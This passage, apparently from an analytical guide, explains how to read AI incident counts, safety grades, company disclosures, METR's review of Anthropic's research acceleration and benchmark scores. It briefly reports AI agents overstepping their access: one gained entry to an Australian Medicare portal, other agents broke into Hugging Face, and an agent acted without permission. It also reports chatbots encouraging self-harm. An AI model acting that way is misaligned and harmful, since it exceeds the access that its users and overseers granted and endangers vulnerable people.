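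Until the OECD finishes relabelling its older records, the earlier part of the line may mix the two methods, and an older copy of the data may not match a newer one. The data for the months before 2023 are also weaker because the monitor did not exist then, so the OECD must have filled them in afterwards from archived news.

Counts for past years keep changing in the AI Incident Database too, as Stanford HAI warns in a footnote to its chart. Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025 in January 2026, 16 fewer than the AI Index later reported. Late additions are the more likely reason for the gap, though a difference in method could also explain it. The count for a year that has just ended will usually rise as more incidents are added. To compare two years fairly, an analyst should use counts taken the same length of time after each year ended, for example in the following January.

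Some incidents are added months late because nobody outside a company knew about them. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, but this became public only in September, so a chart drawn in August would have left it out. The two main trackers would probably have counted it in different months. The AI Incident Database dates an incident by when the harm occurred, so it would add this one to June, while the OECD's software looks for news from the past few days and would add it to September. Many disclosures at once can therefore look like a rise in new incidents in the OECD's data, but raise the totals for earlier months in the AI Incident Database.

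Mengesha and colleagues allow for some of this delay. Their software for searching the databases leaves three months between the end of the latest period and the day of the search, which would have been barely enough for the Medicare case.

### Adjusting for use: chatbots and self-harm

The best way to find out whether harm per use has changed is to estimate use directly. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for a harm that has received heavy press coverage. They considered conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025.

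The researchers first used a language model to find matching entries in two incident databases. It found 2 in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and 8 and 77 in the OECD's monitor. The counts rose sharply, but they mixed very different kinds of entries. Of the AI Incident Database's 12 entries for 2025, 6 concerned individual people, 3 described safety tests, and 3 were broader stories, including one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. When the researchers removed broad stories and duplicates from the OECD's results, the 8 entries for 2024 came down to 1 distinct case and the 77 for 2025 to 3.

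The number of people affected is even less stable. The software assigns each entry a range for the number of harms it describes. For the AI Incident Database, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, nearly all of it from two of the broad stories. The researchers' own rule requires at least three matches in each year to establish a trend, so the rise from 2 to 12 matches should not count as one.

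They therefore built a separate estimate from data on chatbot use. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how many people in the US use any chatbot in a given week. ChatGPT's user numbers, the US share of its users (about 18%) and OpenAI's share of web traffic give about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. Multiply by 0.15%, the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI published this figure for ChatGPT in October 2025.
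3. Add up the weeks to get the number of relevant conversations in each year.
4. Multiply by the share of replies that were undesirable. From OpenAI's test results, the researchers put this at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update to that model.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
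| Matches in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Distinct individual cases among the OECD's matches | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 0.60 | 0.33 | Down 44% |

On this estimate, harmful conversations increased by two-thirds, but the number of conversations in which harm could occur tripled. Chatbots therefore caused harm in a smaller share of these conversations but caused more harm in total. A regulator judging whether safeguards have improved needs the share, while a health service planning for the number of people affected needs the total.

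The databases grew much faster than the estimated harm, which suggests that journalists paid more attention to the subject in 2025. But the comparison is loose, because most of the individual cases in the databases involve a suicide, an injury or a lawsuit, while the estimate counts bad replies, most of which probably had no such outcome.

### How far to trust the correction

The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own figures. The researchers calculated harmful conversations by multiplying relevant conversations by OpenAI's failure rates, so dividing the result by relevant conversations gives an average of those rates. The 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% assumed for every month of that year. User numbers affect the result only by giving busier months more weight. The calculation therefore does not independently check OpenAI's account of its safeguards. Families have sued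 over suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a part, so a chatbot company has an interest in showing improvement.

OpenAI's rates also come from conversations it described as "challenging", so the failure rate in ordinary use may be lower, and both annual totals may be too high. OpenAI published no results for models older than GPT-4o and gave some results only as graphs or relative changes. Models can also behave worse in long conversations, which feature in several of the reported deaths. If these problems affected both years equally, they would not change the direction of the trend.

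The researchers applied OpenAI's rates to every chatbot, an assumption that mattered more as OpenAI's share of users fell. Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini as of May 2026. Most of the high-profile deaths involve teenagers, many of whom use companion apps such as Character.AI, where the chatbot plays a character and tends to agree with the user. Character.AI grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. The average for all users could improve while teenagers on such apps fared worse.

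Annual totals also hide what happened during 2025. Mengesha and colleagues' inputs imply about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024, roughly 140,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025. The weekly number therefore ended slightly below where it began, even though use had grown sevenfold. They acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike and reversal within a period. In this case, a steep rise and a steeper fall appear as a moderate increase.

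### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues sort each type of harm into one of four categories by whether use and harm per use are rising or falling.

| | Use rising | Use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

The self-harm estimates point to "mitigating". To account for uncertainty in the estimates, the researchers assumed each annual harm estimate had a 95% chance of being within a factor of 2 of the truth, and each exposure estimate within a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each draw, counting it as unclassifiable if either trend was nearly flat. The published weights are 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

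The 58.6% weight is lower than the simulation's probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. With these inputs, about 82% of draws show rising use and falling harm per use, and about 14% show both rising. To penalise doubt about direction, the researchers subtract the second share from the first, which leaves about 69%, and divide only that much among the four categories. The rest becomes "unclassifiable". The penalty is deliberately cautious, and a dashboard that showed the weights without explaining it would mislead people.

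The factors of 2 and 1.5 are rough judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. If the harm estimates were good only to within a factor of 3, the weight on mitigating would drop to about 39%, and unclassifiable would become the largest category at about 49%. But the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would raise or lower both and largely cancel out, so the published weights overstate the uncertainty in this respect. I would accept that OpenAI's models improved on OpenAI's tests and treat the percentages only as a sign of moderate confidence.

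### Where the data are better, and where they fail

Self-driving cars make a stronger case because the harm and exposure figures come from different sources. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, mostly of property damage. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, mainly using figures from an industry association and Waymo, the largest operator. Reports per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.4, even though the number of reports nearly doubled. The weight on mitigating was 91%.

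The weakest input is the 2025 mileage, which the researchers scaled up from Waymo's own total using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Either estimate alone would give roughly 4.4 or 7.5 reports per million miles, both below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion holds up well. However, several companies can report the same crash, and a fuller analysis would also estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

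The researchers could not classify three other harms:

- **AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms.** Data from the telecoms company Verizon show breaches across the financial sector rising from 927 to 1,300 in a year, while those at large firms fell from 117 to 50. But about 70% of the breaches in each year had no recorded firm size, so the fall may be noise. No source separates attacks that used AI from the rest, or counts the attacks that failed.
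- **Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors.** The AI Incident Database had six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024, but the number of people they might cover rose from 6 to between 15 and 71. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases in each of those years. Nobody systematically counts searches by state and local police, and the latest data on how many cities use the technology are from 2020.
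- **Deepfake investment scams.** Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only the 2025 report says how many mentioned AI (about 4,400). Nobody knows how many people saw a fake video and ignored it.

For scams, the researchers thought it more likely than not that exposure had grown faster than harm. They still declined to classify the trend, which seems right because both directions were close to guesses.

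Two of these three harms are deliberate, and deliberate harms are the hardest to adjust for use. Miles driven and chatbot conversations can be counted, but attackers don't report their attempts. Of the 346 incidents that Cybernews counted for 2025, 179 involved deepfakes. For around half of the year's entries, then, there may be no usable measure of exposure, and the rise in the count can't be separated into its causes.

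### Shares of coverage

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) analyses the monitor's data without needing to estimate how much AI is used. It sorts the entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. Some shares rose, some fell and some rose only temporarily.

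A change that affects all themes equally doesn't alter their shares. If the monitor starts reading twice as many newspapers, every theme's count may double, but the shares stay the same. Shares still reflect changes that favour some themes over others, such as the shifts in journalists' interests that Chen and colleagues described. The switch to language models in November 2024 may be another such change, if the new method accepts cases of deliberate misuse more readily than the old one.

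A theme's share can also fall while its incidents increase, because shares add up to 100%. Suppose health accounts for 20 of 100 entries in one year and 30 of 300 in the next. Its share halves, from 20% to 10%, although health entries grew by half. An official who saw only the shares might move staff away from a growing problem. The shares reflect what the press is covering, which is useful to a communications team or someone deciding which topics need a better source of data. They can't show whether total harm is rising or whether any use of AI has become safer.

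## Reading company disclosures and safety grades

Reporters rarely learn how a model did in pre-release tests or what its developer would do if it proved dangerous, so outsiders depend mostly on documents that the companies write themselves. A system card comes out with a new model and describes its tests, weaknesses and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy that defines dangerous levels of capability and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches one. A risk report covers the models a company has at a given date and argues that the remaining danger is acceptable. Incident notices describe something that has gone wrong, and companies largely choose which incidents to make public.

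Graders collect these documents, sort the contents by indicator and grade each company. A grade therefore has the same gaps as the documents and also depends on the graders' judgement.

### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. On 20 April, the institute had emailed each company 35 questions on matters companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

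The staff arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged them across reviewers and then across domains. These are the results for four of the companies, with a rough description of the evidence in each domain:

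| Domain (number of indicators) | Main evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment (6) | Companies' accounts of internal and outside tests | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current Harms (9) | Benchmark scores, safeguards, reported incidents, military work | B- | C | D- | F |
| Safety Frameworks (4) | Published policies | B- | C+ | C- | D |
| Existential Safety (4) | Published strategies and research, internal controls | D+ | D+ | F | F |
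| Governance and Accountability (4) | Legal structure, whistleblowing policies and record | B | C | D+ | F |
| Information Sharing (10) | Disclosures, pledges and public positions | B+ | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall (37)** | | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **D+ (1.32)** | **F (0.65)** |

Google DeepMind came third with a C. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The overall grades fit a rule under which a company earns a letter only when its score reaches that letter's value. A B- starts at 2.7 and a D- at 0.7, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The institute gives OpenAI a C+ for the same 2.28 in the text beside the table, but a C+ starts at 2.3, so the C in the table is probably right.

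One reviewer could have changed the headline that no company scored above a C+. If four reviewers graded Anthropic in some domain and one of them had given a B instead of a C, Anthropic's overall score would have risen by about 0.04, just enough for a B-. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

The choice of reviewers probably affects the companies' letter grades more than their ranking. The panel includes Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode, and David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. A panel drawn from industry might have given every company higher grades and still put Anthropic first and Mistral last.

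The grades also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's C for Current Harms is based on evidence up to June, before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anyone who cites that grade in late 2026 should include the cut-off date.

### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The ranks exaggerate Meta's progress. Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all had a D in winter, so little separated fourth place from seventh. If the grade boundaries were the same then, Meta gained at most about 0.3 points in moving from a D to a D+. It passed xAI and Z.ai partly because both dropped, xAI by at least 0.35 points.

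Changes to the index may explain part of xAI's fall. The institute added two indicators to the Current Harms domain, on major incidents and military use. Reviewers criticised xAI in that domain over reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. For the first time, xAI also did not answer the survey, so it lost credit on one indicator and reviewers had less evidence on others. A reader can't tell how much of the F is due to worse conduct rather than the unanswered survey.

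Meta's highest grade was a C- for its written safety framework, which it had recently expanded. It got a D- in Current Harms, the domain closest to actual conduct, partly because of a $375 million jury finding on children's safety. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- in that domain, so Meta would have tied for sixth place on that domain alone.

### Conduct, documents or willingness to answer

The Safety Index mixes all three. Its governance domain covers whistleblowing policies and what happened to people who spoke up. Reviewers found that the record didn't match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. A company with a good policy and a poor record can therefore get the same grade as one with a mediocre policy and no known complaints.

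Information Sharing partly measures willingness to take part in voluntary schemes. Companies get credit for returning the institute's own survey, signing the EU's code of practice and joining other such schemes. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, which a company could decline to do even if it published everything it knows.

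The Risk Assessment domain is meant to cover tests that companies have carried out rather than promised, but most of the evidence comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing poor safety practice from good practice that a company hasn't disclosed.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures documentation more directly. It gives developers one point for each of 100 indicators they meet, such as disclosing the sources of their training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed many of the indicators, so some of the drop is probably due to a harder test. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14 in 2025, but the scores don't measure safety.

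### How much of the work AI does

Companies also publish figures on how much of their own work AI does, which readers can mistake for comparable measures. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

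The two code figures are 19 months apart and may measure different things. Merged code is code that has entered the company's shared codebase. "Accepted" code could mean the same, or it could mean a suggestion that an engineer accepted while typing. Suppose engineers accept 1,000 lines from an AI tool and type 400 themselves, then delete 400 of the AI's lines before merging the rest. AI wrote 71% of the code if it is counted before the deletion and 60% if it is counted after merging. To put both figures on one chart, the companies would have to count at the same stage and in the same unit, with the same rule for code that a person has edited.

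Neither figure measures research output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this can't mean 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Under standard economic assumptions, he still estimates that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree. If Claude wrote 80% of 8 times as much code, people were also merging 1.6 times as much of their own code as before, which is possible but surprising enough to question how Anthropic assigns authorship.

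The 26% is even harder to compare with other figures. Research tasks vary from an hour's debugging to months of work, so the share depends on whether tasks count equally or are weighted by the time they take. Applying "leads" also requires judging who directed the work, and Anthropic used its own Claude models to do this. A change of rater between February and August could have shifted the figure. Another company's figure could go on the same chart only if both companies used the same task list, weights and definition of "leads", and a rater that belonged to neither.

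### Risk levels that don't line up

OpenAI's safety framework has two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", and applies them separately to areas such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 cover chemical and biological weapons only. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for hacking. Three months earlier, Anthropic had judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2. A chart that used these results to rank Astra above Mythos 5 would be comparing a grade for hacking with a grade for chemical and biological weapons.

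The scales are more similar when both cover biology. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a High model can help people with basic training create known threats, and a Critical model can help an expert create a dangerous new threat. Similarly, CB-1 covers known weapons and CB-2 covers novel ones. But OpenAI's Critical level also includes a model that could carry out the whole production process on its own, even for a known, regulated agent. Such a model might be Critical under OpenAI's framework but below CB-2.

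The evidence required for a level can differ too. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking as a precaution, so a level may mean that tests found the capability or only that they couldn't rule it out. Anthropic wrote in its Mythos 5 system card that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed it below CB-2.

To put the two companies on one chart, an analyst would need to match the area of risk, the skill of the attacker, the size of the harm and the standard of proof. Both companies would also have to test with safeguards off and compare the model's help with what an attacker could get elsewhere. The Safety Index's reviewers complained that companies rarely quantify their thresholds. Without numbers, an outsider has little basis for converting one company's scale to the other's.

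### METR's check on Anthropic

Anthropic's framework has an early-warning threshold for the speed of its own research. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than extra computing power or other inputs. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

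METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised the researchers.

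The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that progress on that index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't account for the choice of method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that other ways of analysing the benchmark scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster.

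The answer also depends on which models an analyst can see. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and its later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). At least the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 therefore came from adding data, though a chart of the three figures would look like steady acceleration over a few weeks.

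METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI. If progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold may therefore depend on whether the factor of 2 applies to all progress or only to the part that AI caused. Cotra reads it as applying to all progress and thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

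Employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, where those with access to the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

Anthropic told METR more than it told the public. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the August report put the company's central estimate just below 2 but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A dashboard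 that recorded only "below threshold" in August would have omitted the company's own doubt.

### How independent the checks are

METR published its conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up as well. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement, particularly on the cause of the speed-up.

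METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it free access to their models. It depends on their goodwill for future access, but so far this hasn't kept it from criticising them. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey.

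The terms of external reviews vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing. Reviewers in the November assessment had far more access, but far more of their work was redacted. An index with a single box for "external review" would treat the two alike, so it would be more useful to record what the reviewers saw, who paid them and what the company could remove.

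### What companies tell investors

Companies with shares listed in the United States have to describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they can face legal liability for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The preprint *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such filings had mentioned the kinds of harm that AI systems later caused.

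The researchers merged the records of the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted the incidents and the risks named in the filings into the same 24 types. Its labels agreed closely with a person's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event, and the results for these were:

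| Did the filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither ("missed") | 950 | 50.0% |

Two cases from November 2024 illustrate the method. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the type of risk in the first case but not in the second. "Missed" doesn't mean that a company hid an incident or broke the law, because every incident in the study was already public and a company may omit a risk that it honestly considers immaterial.

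The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false answers or security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when it could cost them money. For example, a person may be able to sue a company for violating their privacy, but no particular person can sue over damage to public debate. The researchers couldn't observe these costs, so this remains an interpretation, though the pattern also appeared within single companies.

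The share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but much of that improvement could have come from standard warnings. A single general sentence about AI making mistakes can cover every later mistake of that type, and almost half of the valid matches that the researchers checked relied on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. The overall result also depends on how strictly the researchers match risks. Companies missed 42% of incidents when the researchers used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and 26% when they counted any mention of an AI harm.

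The study leaves out companies without SEC filings, including major developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so its result can't be used to check the safety grades of private developers. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents, so the result is mainly about those five companies.

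That will change as AI developers list their shares. Cotra notes that Anthropic, in the filing for its planned listing, told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for research acceleration, a stronger warning than the one in its public risk report. Anthropic's research had advanced since August, but legal liability may also have made the company more careful.

### Whether openness costs a company

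A company that looks for its own failures and publishes them gives critics more material and can look worse in incident counts than one that keeps quiet. In the AI Incident Database, for example, a company that names itself adds to its own total, when it might have gone unnamed by staying silent. Companies rarely report their own failures. Of the 1,901 incidents in the securities study, they disclosed only 33 in their filings.

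Headlines can have the same effect. Anthropic invited METR in shortly before its stock-market listing, which led to stories such as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Developers that let no outside group in got no such coverage, though their research may have sped up just as much.

In a smaller example from the Safety Index, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models. It said the outside tests had finished only "after some period of broad internal use", and the institute urged it to assess those risks earlier. The other eight companies may have done the same or worse, but reviewers had no evidence on which to criticise them.

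Overall, though, the index rewarded openness. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, averaging 1.83 against 0.58 for the other four. This doesn't prove that answering raised their grades, since companies with more safety work have more to report. But reviewers also gave credit for disclosing some bad news, praising Alibaba Cloud for reporting its models' tendency to misbehave and for its response when an AI agent acted without permission.

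The graders' answer to the complaint is that a company shouldn't pass by staying silent. The Safety Index's reviewers mark against absolute standards, and a company with nothing to show usually fails. They criticised Anthropic for weakening its pledge to pause development, a criticism that DeepSeek escaped because it has no safety framework. Anthropic still scored higher for its framework, with a B- to DeepSeek's F. Disclosure may also help protect a company's share price. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study that found smaller falls after incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk.

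So disclosure hurts companies in incident counts and news coverage but not, on this evidence, in grades. Grades may still give companies little reason to go beyond a respectable minimum. In the 2025 Transparency Index, the large frontier developers scored in the middle, and the researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have no incentive to lead.

### What changed after the grades

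Developers' clearest response to grading has been to disclose more information. The average score rose from 37 in the first Transparency Index in 2023 to 58 in the second in 2024. During the second round, developers gave the researchers new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, so most of the rise came from disclosures made for the index. The average fell to 40 in 2025, which suggests that developers didn't keep up that level of disclosure, but the indicators were also harder that year, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

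Meta's fuller safety framework helped its grade, but the improvement can't all be credited to the index, because Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU. During the same period, the first four companies' documents became longer, but those companies weakened or dropped one of their most important promises, which was to pause development if their models became too dangerous. xAI, which had a D in winter, did not answer the next survey.

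Disclosure has changed conduct in some other settings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings. Another study found that AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups of people after an independent audit made the gaps public. In both cases, the public could see a specific problem and check later whether it had improved, but a D+ averaged from dozens of indicators doesn't identify a specific problem for a company to fix.

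Vague disclosure rules can make disclosures less informative. Companies' warnings about cybersecurity used to be associated with later breaches, but the association weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 encouraged such warnings and companies included them regardless of their actual risk. The best-known corrections in AI came from outside pressure. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

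## Reading capability scores

Risk dashboards include capability scores because companies' safety frameworks define their risk levels mostly by what a model can do, and because tests give earlier warning than incident counts. A tester can find out whether a model writes working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) before anyone has used the model to break into a computer.

A low score can be reassuring, since a model that fails every hacking task probably won't help an attacker much. But the model may have failed because of how it was tested. Scores depend on who ran the test, what software they put around the model, which version of the tasks they used and how they marked the answers.

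### The software around the model

A language model needs a harness to play a game or repair a program. The harness is software that passes the model information, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. It can make a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

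OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which published both results together. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. These are some of the results, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

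| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness at any setting, and at lower cost. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers because it tests every model under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what a customer could get out of Astra. For a risk assessment, the higher score is usually more relevant, since an attacker can pick whichever software works best.

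Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored about 8 times as much as Sol, not 13.

OpenAI had already complained about Sol's result. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol's score tripled when the company used its own harness, which retained the model's reasoning and condensed conversations. A developer knows how to get the best from its model but also benefits from a high score, so such a result needs an outside check. ARC Prize's later tests of Astra supported OpenAI's view that these settings matter.

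Comparisons with people depend on the conditions too. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median for participants who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. But Astra could keep notes, while participants had no scratch pad. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

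### Scoring rules and faulty tasks

OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model can operate a computer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 20.6% when only fully completed tasks count, while Astra scores 72.6% with partial credit. Because the scoring methods differ, the gap between these figures doesn't measure how much better Astra is. On a test of ten tasks with five steps each, a model that completes two tasks and four steps of each of the others would score 20% for full completion and 84% with partial credit.

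Whether a test should give partial credit depends on the risk being assessed. A model working alone may achieve nothing by completing four-fifths of a cyberattack, so full completion is the natural measure of what it can do unaided. Partial credit is more informative if a skilled person could finish the last step.

A benchmark's tasks can change between versions. FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI commissioned, has four tiers of problems. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the first version had errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 40% of those in Tier 4. Epoch AI has since released a corrected version, and it rescales old scores in its capability index so that the highest achievable score becomes 100%. For example, Epoch AI recorded 19% for GPT-5 mini, at a medium reasoning setting, on the original Tiers 1–3. The most any model could have earned was 57%, so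 the rescaled score is 19 ÷ 57, or 33%.

OpenAI advertised a score of 98% for Astra on Tier 4, which no model could have achieved if 40% of the benchmark's reference answers were wrong. A chart that combined this score with unadjusted scores from the first version of the benchmark would make progress look faster than it was. Rescaling the older scores removes most of the distortion, but it can't show which of the faulty problems a particular model would have solved.

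In 2026 OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. OpenAI examined 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The 59.4% rate does not apply to all 500 because OpenAI chose the problems most likely to be faulty.

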